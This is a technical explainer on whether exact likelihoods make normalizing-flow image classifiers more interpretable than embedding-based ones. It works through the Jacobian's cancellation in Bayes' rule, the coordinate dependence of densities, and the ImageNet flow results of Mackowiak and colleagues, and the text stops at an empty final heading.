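# Do exact likelihoods make normalizing-flow classifiers easier to interpret than embedding-based classifiers?

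## The two kinds of classifier and the claim that one is more readable

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture. Most current classifiers use a neural network to turn the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers much shorter than the picture, and then apply a simple rule to the embedding to choose the label. A rarer kind uses probability densities to compute how probable the picture would be under each class, and then compares the results. A flow classifier is a classifier of this second kind that gets its densities from a normalizing flow, a neural network that runs backwards as well as forwards and gives an exact density for any input. Several research groups have argued that people can interpret a flow classifier's decisions more easily than those of an embedding-based classifier.

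### How a flow assigns a density

*How Generative Models Generate* (2026), a guide to the field, describes a flow as a reversible transformation between a simple base distribution and the space of observations. The base is usually a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve in many dimensions. Write x for the input, f for the network and z = f(x) for the latent code, which contains exactly as many numbers as x. To find the density of x, one looks up the density of z under the Gaussian and then corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, build their model on this correction, the change-of-variables formula:

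log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

Here J(x), the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of each output of f with respect to each input. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f scales a tiny volume around x, and the logarithm of that factor is the Jacobian term.

A one-dimensional example shows why the correction is needed. Let z = f(x) = 2x, and let z follow the standard normal distribution, whose density at zero is about 0.40. Each interval of z corresponds to an interval of x half as wide with the same probability, so the density of x at zero is about 0.80. The Jacobian term, log 2, accounts for this doubling in the log-density, and without it the density of x would not integrate to one.

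"Exact" here means that the formula gives the model's own density without approximation. How well that density matches the world depends on training. Some other generative models don't provide an exact likelihood. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, typically need dozens to hundreds of runs of the network to compute a reliable stand-in for it (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025, *Your VAR Model Is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*).

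For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels the Jacobian would have 150,528 rows and as many columns, and computing a general determinant of that size is hopeless. Dinh and colleagues get round this with the affine coupling layer. It splits its input into two parts, copies the first, and rescales and shifts the second by amounts that depend on the first:

y₁ = x₁

y₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

The multiplication is element by element. Inverting the layer doesn't require inverting s or t, so both can be ordinary neural networks of any complexity. The inverse sets x₁ = y₁, computes s and t from it again, and then computes x₂ = (y₂ − t(y₁)) · exp(−s(y₁)). For example, suppose x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and for an input of 1 the scale exp(s) is 2 and the shift t is 1. The layer outputs y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 3 · 2 + 1 = 7. Computing s and t from y₁ gives the same scale and shift, so x₂ = (7 − 1)/2 = 3.

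The determinant takes little compute because the copied half does not depend on the other half. This puts a block of zeros in the upper right of the Jacobian and makes it triangular, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries, which are ones for the copied part and exp(s) for the rest. The complicated derivatives of s and t sit below the diagonal and don't affect the determinant. As *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) points out, a program only has to sum the outputs of s to get the log-determinant. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes a tradeoff in which one layer doesn't fully mix its inputs but has an exact inverse and an efficient determinant. Stacking many layers and changing which part each one copies restores the mixing. The log-determinants of the layers add up, and the inverses are applied in reverse order.

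Because a flow must be reversible, none of its layers may discard information. This rules out max-pooling, a standard way of shrinking an image inside a network. In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) trained a flow classifier on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. They had to replace pooling with reversible transforms, and their network needs about twice the computation of ResNet-50, the ordinary classifier they compare it with. *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) still lists numerical instability and architectural constraints among the obstacles to scaling flows up to image generation.

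### From densities to a decision

A flow with a single Gaussian as its base has no notion of classes. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Normalizing Flows*, gave each class y a Gaussian of its own in the latent space, centred on a mean μ_y. With unit variance, the class-conditional likelihood is then

log p(x|y) = log N(f(x); μ_y, I) + log |det J(x)|

where N is the Gaussian density. Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into the posterior, the probability of each class given the picture:

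p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The prior p(y) is how common the class is, and the marginal likelihood p(x) is the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over all classes. The classifier picks the class with the highest posterior. If the classes are equally common, this is the class whose mean is nearest to z, and the boundary between two classes is a plane halfway between their means. In image space, the same boundary can be curved, depending on f.

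A generative classifier models p(x|y) and then applies Bayes' rule, while a discriminative classifier outputs p(y|x) directly. *Flowing Backwards* (2025) uses another kind of flow classifier, in which the network takes the class as an extra input. To classify an image, it sets this input to an equal blend of all the classes, computes a single log-likelihood, and picks the class towards which that likelihood increases most steeply. The same image has a different latent code for each class input, so likelihoods can be compared across classes, but there is no single latent space in which the classes are laid out.

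### Embedding-based classifiers and how people explain them

An embedding-based classifier has an encoder and a simple head. The encoder usually discards a lot of information. ResNet-50, for example, reduces the 150,528 numbers of an image to 2,048. A linear head computes one weighted sum of these features per class, while a nearest-neighbour head finds the training images with the most similar embeddings and takes a vote among their labels. *Growing to See* (2026) tests an encoder on ImageNet with both heads, using between 10 and 200 neighbours from about 1.28 million training images. The encoder often stays fixed while the heads change. For example, *DINOv3* (2025) evaluates the frozen features of one large encoder on tasks from segmentation to tracking, using light heads like these.

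The prototype head resembles the last step of a flow classifier. In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) average the embeddings of a class's examples to get its prototype, and assign a new picture to the class with the nearest prototype. They show that this amounts to fitting a mixture of densities in the embedding, with one cluster per class. They also show that with squared Euclidean distance, the clusters are spherical Gaussians and the head is linear. When the squared distance between an embedding e and a prototype c is expanded, the only term without c is the squared length of e. That term is the same for every class, so it drops out and leaves an expression linear in e. *Infinite Mixture Prototypes for Few-Shot Learning* (2019) extends the idea to several clusters per class.

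Four sorts of explanation are common for models like these.

- Saliency maps colour the regions of a picture that mattered most for the prediction, and *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of the field, describes them as mostly post hoc, meaning that someone computes them after training without changing the model.
- Prototype explanations compare the picture, or a part of it, with a stored example of the class.
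- Concept explanations tie the decision to properties that people have names for, a response to the weakness that Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, describe: highlighted pixels are hard to connect with anything meaningful.
- Counterfactual explanations, in the account of *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), generate altered inputs that lead to a different prediction.

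Not all embedding-based classifiers are explained only after the fact. Prototype networks and concept bottlenecks make the explanation part of the decision. A concept bottleneck, for example, must first predict a set of named concepts and then predict the class from them.

### The claim, and a dissent

Dinh and colleagues listed "an interpretable latent space" among the merits of their flow in 2016. Izmailov and colleagues claimed interpretability for their classifier three years later, under the motto "what I cannot create, I do not understand". Mackowiak and colleagues made the fullest case. They object that post hoc explanations vary with the method used and come with "no guarantee" that they reflect what the network does inside. They argue that a flow classifier needs no separate explanation algorithm because its decision depends only on where the latent code lies relative to the class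 means. A plot of those positions therefore shows the decision itself, and a heatmap can split the model's own output over the regions of the image. They grant that other algorithms can produce similar pictures for ordinary classifiers, but argue that the flow's pictures come from its own structure.

Their other argument is that likelihoods show whether a picture fits any of the classes. Posterior probabilities always sum to one, so a fifty-fifty split between cat and dog shows only that the two are equally probable. Suppose training pictures typically score a log-likelihood near −100. One new picture scores −100 as both a cat and a dog, and another scores −1,000 as both. The first fits both classes and the second fits neither, but a classifier that outputs only the posterior gives fifty-fifty for each. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the likelihoods help a person only if real flows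 give low values to pictures the person would also find out of place, which is an empirical question.

Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues (2024), in *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That*, build a prototype network on top of a flow. They fault other generative models for lacking an exact likelihood, which they call "an important consideration for explainability". They don't argue for that claim, but they do explain why an exact inverse helps. An ordinary encoder can map quite different images to the same point, so a prototype can't be converted exactly back into an image, and designers commonly show the nearest training image instead. A flow's inverse, f⁻¹, turns any point in the latent space into an image.

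Chen and colleagues claim that their model's tractable likelihood "inherently provides visual explainability", though the model is not a flow. It breaks an image into discrete tokens, which are codes for small pieces of the picture at several scales, and predicts them from coarse to fine. Because it gives a probability for every token, they can compare that probability with and without the class label and colour the places where the label makes the most difference.

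Jain, Varshney and colleagues took the opposite view in *DECAFS* (July 2026), writing that flow-based models are "hard to interpret due to their complex latent embeddings". They object that f entangles factors such as colour, shape and size, so no single coordinate of z changes an object's colour while keeping its shape and size. They add a second network that produces a better-organised latent space, and align that space with the flow's own.

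Some of this disagreement is about what "interpretable" means. Jain and colleagues, who study controlled generation of images and molecules, would call a latent space interpretable if each direction in it governed one property. Mackowiak and colleagues, who study classification, only need classes to form simple clusters. A flow can meet the second standard and fail the first, since giving each class a Gaussian doesn't constrain what any single coordinate means. The complaint still partly applies to flow classifiers. A latent-space plot may show that a photograph fell between two breeds of dog without showing what in the photograph put it there, because the difficult part of the computation happened inside f. Embedding-based classifiers have the same problem. Snell and colleagues suggest that the simple final step in their classifier works because the encoder can learn all the necessary non-linearity.

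### Three tests for an explanation

Whether a flow's explanations deserve the name depends on what one asks of them, and three demands recur in the evidence.

The weakest requirement is faithfulness, which means that the picture must reflect what the model computed, whether or not anyone finds it convincing. A flow classifier has an initial advantage here because its heatmaps and plots can come directly from quantities used in the decision. But there are infinitely many ways to split a number into parts that add up correctly. For example, a heatmap that gave every region of the image an equal share of the log-posterior would have the correct total but wouldn't show which regions mattered to the decision.

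The explanation must therefore also show the features that drive the decision. One way to check this is with insertion and deletion scores, which Chen and colleagues use. They rank the parts of an image by the importance the explanation gives them, then add or remove them in that order and track the probability of the true class. If removing the parts ranked most important barely changes that probability, the explanation identified the wrong parts. A stricter check uses artificial data in which the experimenter decided beforehand which feature would matter.

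The last demand is that an explanation help a person predict what the model will do with the next picture, or notice that the model relies on something it should ignore. An accurate explanation can still fail here if readers cannot use it to predict what the model will do, and a persuasive picture sometimes gives people confidence in a wrong account of the model. Only experiments with people can show whether an explanation meets this demand.

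### Three possible sources of readability

Proponents credit flows in general, but a flow classifier differs from a standard network in several ways, any of which might account for the claimed gain in interpretability. It models a density, so it assigns a likelihood to each input. It is invertible, so one can recover x exactly from z and produce an image from any other latent point. It also arranges the classes as simple clusters in latent space and classifies inputs by distance. Some existing models have only some of these properties.

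| Model | Likelihood of the image | Exact inverse | Simple class clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow with one Gaussian per class (Izmailov and colleagues, Mackowiak and colleagues) | yes, for each class | yes | yes |
| Flow with the class as an input (*Flowing Backwards*) | yes, for each class | yes, once the class is fixed | no |
| Flow with a separate classifier on its latent code | yes, without regard to class | yes | not by design |
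| Token-by-token model (Chen and colleagues) | yes, for each class, over tokens | no | no |
| Prototypical network (Snell and colleagues) | no | no | yes |

The arguments for flows depend on different properties in the table. Distinguishing an input that fits both classes from one that fits neither requires a likelihood. Chen and colleagues' token maps also require a likelihood, but they don't use a flow. Turning a prototype into an image requires the inverse. The latent-space plots require class clusters, which Snell and colleagues get from an ordinary encoder that discards most of its input. Comparing a flow classifier with a ResNet changes all three properties at once, so even a clear win for the flow wouldn't show whether the exact likelihood contributed.

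## What the algebra says the likelihood contributes to a decision

Part of that question needs no experiment, because Bayes' rule fixes which parts of a likelihood can reach the decision. In the design of Izmailov and colleagues, all classes share one network f, and each class has its own Gaussian in the latent space. With z = f(x), the full posterior is

p(y|x) = N(z; μ_y, I) · |det J(x)| · p(y) / Σ_k N(z; μ_k, I) · |det J(x)| · p(k)

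The factor |det J(x)| depends on the picture but not on the class. It appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it divides out. The constant in front of each Gaussian divides out too. If the classes are equally common, this leaves

p(y|x) = exp(−½‖z − μ_y‖²) / Σ_k exp(−½‖z − μ_k‖²)

The posterior therefore depends only on the distances from z to the class means, and the classifier picks the class with the nearest mean. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *ECINN*, point out that this holds "independent of the Jacobian determinant", and Mackowiak and colleagues note the same cancellation in an appendix. Skipping the Jacobian term at test time would not change the labels or their probabilities.

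The Jacobian term does matter during training. The loss that Mackowiak and colleagues use has one part for how well the densities fit the pictures and another for how well the model separates the classes. The Jacobian term appears only in the first part, where it influences the shape of f and therefore where f maps each picture in the latent space. Once training ends, it has no further effect on the choice between classes.

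### A worked example

Suppose the latent space has two dimensions and there are two equally common Gaussian classes, with means (2, 0) and (−2, 0) and unit variances. A picture has the latent code (0.5, 3) and a Jacobian term of −7. Its squared distance is 1.5² + 3² = 11.25 to the first mean and 2.5² + 3² = 15.25 to the second. The log-density of each class at this code is −log 2π (about −1.84) minus half the squared distance to its mean. Adding the Jacobian term gives log-likelihoods of −1.84 − 5.63 − 7 ≈ −14.46 for the first class and −1.84 − 7.63 − 7 ≈ −16.46 for the second. They differ by 2, so the posterior probability of the first class is 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88.

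The table below changes one thing at a time.

| Latent code | Jacobian term | Log-likelihood, first class | Log-likelihood, second class | Posterior, first class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 3) | −7 | −14.46 | −16.46 | 0.88 |
| (0.5, 0) | −7 | −9.96 | −11.96 | 0.88 |
| (0.5, 3) | −20 | −27.46 | −29.46 | 0.88 |
| (0, 3) | −7 | −15.34 | −15.34 | 0.50 |

Moving the code from (0.5, 3) to (0.5, 0) raises both log-likelihoods by 4.5, which makes the picture's density about 90 times as high under either class. The picture is now far more ordinary under the model, but the posterior doesn't change. Changing the Jacobian term to −20 lowers the density under both classes and also leaves the posterior unchanged. Shifting the code half a unit along the line between the means, as in the last row, turns a fairly confident decision into a tie, yet changes neither log-likelihood by much more than 1.

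The decision can therefore stay the same after a large change in the likelihood and change after a small one. This matters in practice because only a tiny part of the likelihood separates the classes in natural images.

### The same rule as a linear layer

The squared length of z drops out of the comparison, as it did for the prototypes of Snell and colleagues, and leaves each class with the score

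μ_y · z − ½‖μ_y‖² + log p(y)

This is a weighted sum of the latent coordinates plus a constant, the same calculation that the last layer of an ordinary classifier performs on its embedding. If we leave out the equal priors, the scores in the example are −1 and −3, and their difference is still 2.

The equivalence also holds for Gaussians that aren't spherical, provided they all have the same covariance matrix Σ. The weights then become μ_yᵀΣ⁻¹ and the constant becomes −½μ_yᵀΣ⁻¹μ_y + log p(y), as *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) sets out. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses the equivalence in the other direction. It fits one Gaussian per class to the features of an ordinary trained classifier, which gives a generative classifier without retraining. The equivalence doesn't prove that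 the features are Gaussian, because any factor common to all classes cancels from the posterior, so a single linear layer is compatible with infinitely many densities.

Ordinary classifiers can also drift towards the nearest-mean rule without being designed to. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training three kinds of network on seven datasets after the training error had reached zero. The last-layer features of each class clustered more and more tightly around their mean, and the networks came closer to simply choosing the class with the nearest mean. A reader who finds the nearest-mean rule understandable could therefore say much the same of many networks that have no likelihood.

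Mackowiak and colleagues describe measuring the distance from z to each of the 1,000 class means in their ImageNet flow as the analogue of ResNet-50's final linear layer. Learning every coordinate of every mean would take about 150 million parameters, so they restrict the means to a form with about 19 million, compared with roughly 2 million in ResNet-50's last layer. The 3,072 coordinates that hold averages over the whole image have by far the largest influence on the classification, and ResNet-50 also classifies from 2,048 such averages. Still, leaving the remaining coordinates out of the class means lowers the flow's accuracy by several percentage points.

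Only differences between class scores affect the decision, and with K classes these differences depend on at most K − 1 directions in the latent space. Theisen, Wang and colleagues use this fact to simplify the integrals in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021). With 1,000 classes and a latent code z of 150,528 numbers, at most 999 directions can affect the decision. Moving z along any of the other 149,529 changes the likelihood but not the posterior, as with the second coordinate in the example.

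### When the Jacobian term stays in

The Jacobian term cancels even when the decision rule is not linear. If each class has its own covariance, the quadratic terms no longer match and the boundary between two classes is curved in the latent space, but the Jacobian term still cancels because the classes share one f. Izmailov and colleagues write their posterior in this more general form.

When the classes have unequal covariances, the overall position of a picture can influence the choice. If the second class in the example has a variance of 4 in each direction instead of 1, the posterior of the first class at (0.5, 3) falls from 0.88 to about 0.09, because the wider Gaussian gives distant points a higher density. At (0.5, 0) the posterior is about 0.74, so changing the second coordinate, which was irrelevant to the decision before, can now reverse it.

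The Jacobian term affects the decision only when it differs between classes, which happens when each class has its own flow. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) trains one flow per class, then applies Bayes' rule to get exact posteriors for a synthetic benchmark. As a one-dimensional example, suppose the first class uses f₁(x) = x and the second uses f₂(x) = 2x, with a standard Gaussian base for both and equal class priors. At x = 0, both latent codes are 0 and both latent densities are 0.40. The Jacobian terms are 0 and log 2, and this difference alone makes the second class twice as probable, with a posterior of two thirds.

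Feeding the label into the layers of a single network has the same effect. *The Coupling Within* (2026) writes its flow as f(x, c), where c is a condition, so the Jacobian can change with c. *SAFe* (2026), a method for spotting unfamiliar objects in segmented scenes, gives each class its own Gaussian, with separate variances, and also passes a class embedding to the coupling layers.

*Semi-Conditional Normalizing Flows for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Atanov, Volokhova et al., 2019) combines a large flow shared by all classes with a small flow whose scale and shift depend on the label. The large flow processes the image first, and the small flow then transforms only the most heavily processed part of its output. The large flow's Jacobian is the same for every class, so it cancels in the posterior, but the small flow's Jacobian remains.

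They tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with labels for only 100 of the 60,000 training images. The small conditional flow had an error of 1.9%, and replacing it with one Gaussian per class raised the error to 14.2%. Yet the two models fit the images almost equally well, at 1.145 and 1.143 bits per dimension (the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of input values, where lower is better). The density score, averaged over whole images, did not reflect the difference in classification, even though one model made about seven times as many mistakes.

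The more accurate model, the conditional flow, had a latent space that was harder to interpret. Atanov and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the conditional flow's output, and on new digits it did little better than guessing. A classifier trained on the shared flow's output was almost perfect. They attribute this to maximum likelihood training, which favors flows that spread data out while keeping it in the dense region of the Gaussian. If each class has its own map, every class can spread over the same region, and the final code no longer shows which class a digit belongs to. A latent-space plot would then be useless for telling the classes apart, although the likelihoods still identify the digit. *SAFe* shows that a model can keep separate class Gaussians alongside label inputs, but distance to a mean is then only part of its decision.

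### Reading the class from one gradient

*Flowing Backwards* applies a class-conditional flow to ImageNet. Its base model, TARFlow, splits each image into patches, then rescales and shifts each patch by amounts that a transformer computes from the preceding patches. Because the transformer also receives the class label, the Jacobian term can vary by class and doesn't cancel when the class likelihoods are compared. Applying Bayes' rule directly would require 1,000 likelihoods per image, one for each class.

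The method instead makes one forward and backward pass using an equal blend of the classes. Each class has a learned embedding E_k, a list of numbers that represents the label inside the network. The blend's weights depend on 1,000 adjustable scores, which all start at zero so that the weights are equal. The method takes the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to these scores and predicts the class with the largest component.

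Working out the gradient shows what the prediction depends on. Let g be the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the blended embedding Ē. The component for class k is then

(E_k − Ē) · g / K

Because Ē is the same for every class, the predicted class is the one with the largest E_k · g. This is again a linear rule, with g as the picture's feature vector and the class embeddings as weights. It agrees with a full comparison of likelihoods if the log-likelihood changes roughly linearly between the blend and each class. *Flowing Backwards* also tried several gradient steps instead of one, with various learning rates and stopping rules, and found that these choices barely affected the predictions. Taking several gradient steps is still different from comparing all 1,000 likelihoods.

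After a million training iterations on the likelihood alone, the classifier reached 39.97% accuracy on 64 by 64 pixel images. For 256 by 256 pixel images, the flow was trained on compressed codes from a separate autoencoder, and the classifier reached 40.22%. Its accuracy at this higher resolution had been 45.97% after 400,000 iterations, so it fell during later training even as the generated images improved. At the lower resolution, accuracy rose slightly between those two points.

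The main contribution of *Flowing Backwards* is a training method that raises these numbers by pulling the flow's internal features towards those of DINOv2, an embedding model trained separately on a large collection of images. Accuracy rises to 57.02% at the lower resolution and 56.24% at the higher, and the best variant in the experiments reaches 61.63%. The gain depended heavily on the choice of embedding model. In a shorter run at 64 by 64 pixels, the flow scored 37.43% without guidance and 57.35% with DINOv2, but only 38.99% with CLIP and 37.57% with MAE, two other well-known image encoders. All three encoders improved the generated images. Much of the class information in the best models therefore seems to come from DINOv2, and the exact likelihood alone did not supply it.

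### Densities depend on coordinates

In a shared flow, then, the absolute level of the likelihood doesn't help to choose a class. It might still measure how ordinary a picture is, which was the other argument for likelihoods. But a density is probability per unit of volume, and the volume depends on how the picture is encoded as numbers.

Suppose a picture is a single pixel with brightness x between 0 and 1, and in one class the density is 2x. A bright pixel at 0.9 has density 1.8 and a dark one at 0.1 has density 0.2, so the bright pixel looks nine times as probable. If we record the same pixels as x², the density becomes 1 everywhere and the difference disappears. If we record them as x⁴, the dark pixel has density 50 and the bright one has about 0.62. Each recording can be converted exactly into the others, so only the scale has changed.

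If a second, equally common class has density 2(1 − x), the two densities at a brightness of 0.9 are 1.8 and 0.2, so the first class has a posterior of 0.9. On the x⁴ scale, the densities are about 0.617 and 0.069, but the posterior is still 0.9 because changing the scale divides both densities by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, under mild conditions on the data, any continuous score that stays above some positive number can be turned into a density. For each such score, there is an invertible change of coordinates after which the density of every input equals its score. The construction stretches one coordinate at each point by p/s, the ratio of the old density p to the desired score s. The change-of-variables formula divides p by this ratio, which leaves s. An adversary could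 therefore make any chosen picture look ordinary or strange, even with a perfect model of the data.

The problem remains even when the overall distribution is fixed. Le Lan and Dinh show that, in two or more dimensions, an invertible map can swap the densities of two chosen points without changing the overall distribution. So knowing that a flow turns the data into a perfect standard Gaussian doesn't determine which images land near the centre and which land far out.

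Le Lan and Dinh largely accept that nobody stores photographs in coordinates built to mislead a density model, but they point out that ordinary pixel values result from camera settings, processing and downsampling that nobody chose with densities in mind. A picture in a fixed pixel format has a definite likelihood, but reading that likelihood as a measure of strangeness assumes that equal volumes in that format are a sensible standard of comparison. The earlier contrast between a picture that fits both cat and dog and one that fits neither needs the same assumption, because a change of coordinates could give both pictures the same log-likelihood while leaving each posterior at fifty-fifty.

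Classification has no such dependence. Theisen and colleagues prove that the Bayes error, the lowest error rate possible on a given distribution, stays the same under every invertible map, because the Jacobian factors cancel in the likelihood ratios between classes. They can therefore calculate the exact Bayes error for a trained flow from its latent Gaussians alone. For two equally common classes with unit variances, it depends only on the distance between the means. In the worked example that distance is 4, so the best possible classifier would mislabel about 2.3% of pictures drawn from the model, for any invertible f. This error rate applies to real pictures only to the extent that the model fits them.

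Le Lan and Dinh similarly suggest dividing p(x) by a second density that represents the background or the expected anomalies. The ratio no longer depends on coordinates, but someone has to choose the second density.

### What only the flow provides

For a shared flow with equal class covariances, an encoder that kept only the directions between the class means could make all the same decisions as the flow. In the two-dimensional example, it would keep the first coordinate and discard the second. The codes (0.5, 3) and (0.5, 0) would become the same point, and the posterior would still be 0.88. The flow keeps the second coordinate and can still use it for purposes other than the decision.

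A flow classifier can compute p(x), a density for the whole picture. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* gives embedding-based classifiers a partial substitute, scoring an input by the distance from its features to the closest class Gaussian. That score can flag features that fit no class, but two pictures with the same features get the same score. A flow can assign them different densities, though those densities depend on the choice of coordinates.

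The flow can also run backwards exactly, and Hvilshøj and colleagues use this to build counterfactual images. They calculate how far z must move along the difference between two classes' average latent codes to reach the decision boundary, then convert the new code into an image. None of these steps requires the value of the Jacobian term.

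## Heatmaps and latent-space plots from a flow classifier on ImageNet

The ImageNet study by Mackowiak and colleagues is the fullest demonstration of what people can learn from a flow classifier. The Jacobian term cancels from the model's decisions, so plotting them requires only the latent code and the class means. The plots' usefulness depends on how training arranged the latent space, and this model needed a special loss.

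### A loss in two parts

Training a flow classifier in the obvious way, by maximising log p(x|y) for the correct class, works badly. Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020) tried it in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their classifier mislabelled 61.75% of the test images, compared with 6.51% for a ResNet with the same number of parameters.

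Bayes' rule shows why:

−log p(x|y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x) + log p(y)

The last term doesn't depend on the network. The first measures how well the density fits the picture regardless of class, and the second measures how well the model identifies the class. With 1,000 equally common classes, a model that ignores the class loses only about 10 bits per picture (log₂ 1,000) on the second term. The first term is hundreds of thousands of bits for an ImageNet picture, so modelling textures slightly better improves the total far more than telling classes apart does.

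Ardizzone and colleagues' model, the IB-INN, gives the two terms separate weights:

L = L_X + β L_Y

L_X = −log p(x) = −log Σ_k p(k) N(z; μ_k, I) − log |det J(x)|

L_Y = −log p(y|x)

L_X only requires the latent code to land near some class mean. L_Y pulls the code towards the correct mean and pushes it away from the others. With equal weights, the two terms sum to the ordinary class-conditional likelihood. The push away from the other means then cancels out, and Ardizzone and colleagues explain that the class means tend to collapse together.

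The name comes from the information bottleneck, the principle that a network should discard information about its input while keeping whatever predicts the label. A flow discards nothing, so its code holds infinite information about the input. Adding a little noise to each picture makes this information finite, and minimising it then provably amounts to minimising L_X as the noise becomes small.

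In practice, they divide L_X by the number of input values, so a nominal β of 1 gives the class term 3,072 times its natural weight on CIFAR-10 and about 150,000 times on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, this weighting reduces the error to 10.27%.

### Accuracy against density

Mackowiak and colleagues trained the ImageNet flow with several values of β. They report accuracy with predictions pooled over ten crops of each picture.

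| Model | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (density only) | – | 2.59 |
| β = 1 | 67.30% | 4.34 |
| β = 2 | 71.73% | 6.14 |
| β = 4 | 73.69% | 8.72 |
| β = 8 | 74.59% | 12.35 |
| β = 32 | 76.18% | 22.68 |
| β = ∞ (classes only) | 76.27% | 47.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.40% | – |

The flow's accuracy comes within about one percentage point of ResNet-50's, but only when the flow is a poor density model. Pixel values have 256 levels, so a model that treated every level as equally likely would score 8 bits per dimension. From β = 4 upwards, the flow does worse than this uniform model, even though its likelihoods are still exact. At β = ∞, training does not reward a good density at all, but one could still draw the decision plots and class heatmaps described below.

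These results date from 2020 and 2021, but the newer ImageNet flow in *Flowing Backwards* classifies much less accurately, reaching 61.63% in its best variant. The results aren't directly comparable, since that flow works at a lower resolution and has no loss term for separating classes. It still shows a similar tension between accuracy and image quality, as its most accurate variant produced worse images than one that scored 57.35%.

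Recent work on flows mostly concerns generation. *Bidirectional Normalizing Flow* (2025) and *Normalizing Trajectory Models* (2026) compare their ImageNet models by FID, which measures how closely the statistics of generated images match those of real ones (lower is better). The first reaches 2.39 in a single step and the second reaches 2.80 in 16 steps, but FID doesn't measure how well a flow classifies.

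### Plots of the latent space

A classification depends on where the latent code lies among 1,000 class means, which can't be plotted directly. For each image, Mackowiak and colleagues take the five most probable classes and use the five-dimensional space spanned by their means. The plot's horizontal axis runs through the means of the top two classes. A point's height is its distance from that axis, regardless of direction. Circles show where most of each class's Gaussian lies.

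Mackowiak and colleagues give four examples:

- A groenendael, a black sheepdog, gets 91.5% for the correct breed and 1.7% for American black bear.
- A missile gets 54.6% for missile and 45.2% for projectile, two labels that can both fit the same object.
- A refrigerator gets 28.2% for refrigerator and 27.8% for Siamese cat, which they describe as a picture with several plausible interpretations.
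- A miniature poodle gets 10.3% for Arabian camel and 8.6% for seat belt, which they describe as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.

The horizontal position exactly determines the choice between the top two classes. If their means are Δ apart and the code lies t units horizontally from the midpoint towards the first mean, the log-odds in favour of the first class are Δ · t.

The height is harder to interpret because it has no effect on the choice between the top two classes and merges several directions into one number. The other classes share 44% of the probability for the refrigerator and 81% for the poodle, but the height can't show which classes these are. The plot also omits every direction outside the five-dimensional space. A typical draw from a unit Gaussian in 150,528 dimensions lies about 388 units from the mean, almost entirely in the omitted directions. A picture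 could therefore look ordinary in the plot even if its full latent code were abnormally far from every class.

Mackowiak and colleagues also made a latent-space plot that needs no projection. They picked ten ImageNet classes, constrained the ten class means to lie in a plane, and fine-tuned the network until it reached 90% accuracy on those classes. Each class covers the polygon of points closest to its mean, so one plot shows the whole decision rule.

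They use this drawing to follow adversarial attacks, in which an algorithm alters a picture slightly until the classifier assigns it to a chosen class. Here that class is the harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders. The attack first moves the latent code across the boundary into the harvestman polygon, then shrinks the alteration while keeping the code inside. The model's confidence depends on the difference between squared distances, so it keeps rising beyond the harvestman mean, in regions where few real pictures land. The plot makes this useful fact about the decision rule easy to see, but it comes from a simplified model, and an ordinary network whose last layer used only two features could be drawn the same way.

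### Distances between classes

The next picture is a table of the distances between class means. Similar classes tend to be close together, and in the full table of 1,000 classes the dogs form a large visible block. Anyone can make a similar table from an ordinary feed-forward network by averaging its embeddings for each class and measuring the distances between the averages. The prototypical networks of Snell and colleagues classify by distance to such averages. Mackowiak and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that an ordinary network can't provide such a table because it has no comparable latent space.

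The flow does give the distances a scale. Because each class is a Gaussian with unit variance, the distance Δ between two means determines an expected uncertainty, which is the probability that the model gives on average to the less likely of the two classes. The formulas in the paper's appendix reduce to

expected uncertainty = Φ(−Δ/2)

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a. For tabby cat and tiger cat the expected uncertainty is 20%, so their means must be about 1.68 apart.

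Mackowiak and colleagues say the 20% holds "by construction", because it is an average over codes drawn from the model's own Gaussians. Real cat photographs would have the same average if their codes followed those Gaussians, but the paper doesn't compare the two.

The distances also depend on label smoothing, which makes each training label slightly uncertain. It is used because, with ordinary labels, the loss would keep pushing the means further apart. Training uses a value of 0.05, and another value would probably have produced different distances and percentages.

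They suggest that this built-in uncertainty may be one reason the flow is better calibrated than ResNet-50, meaning that its confidence is closer to how often it is right. When a model is at least 99.7% confident, it should be wrong at most 0.3% of the time. ResNet-50 is wrong 6.75 times as often as that, compared with 5.12 times for the flow with β = ∞ and 3.87 times for β = 1. The β = ∞ flow and ResNet-50 have essentially the same training loss, which fits the suggestion. But their architectures also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the class Gaussians.

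### Splitting the posterior over the picture

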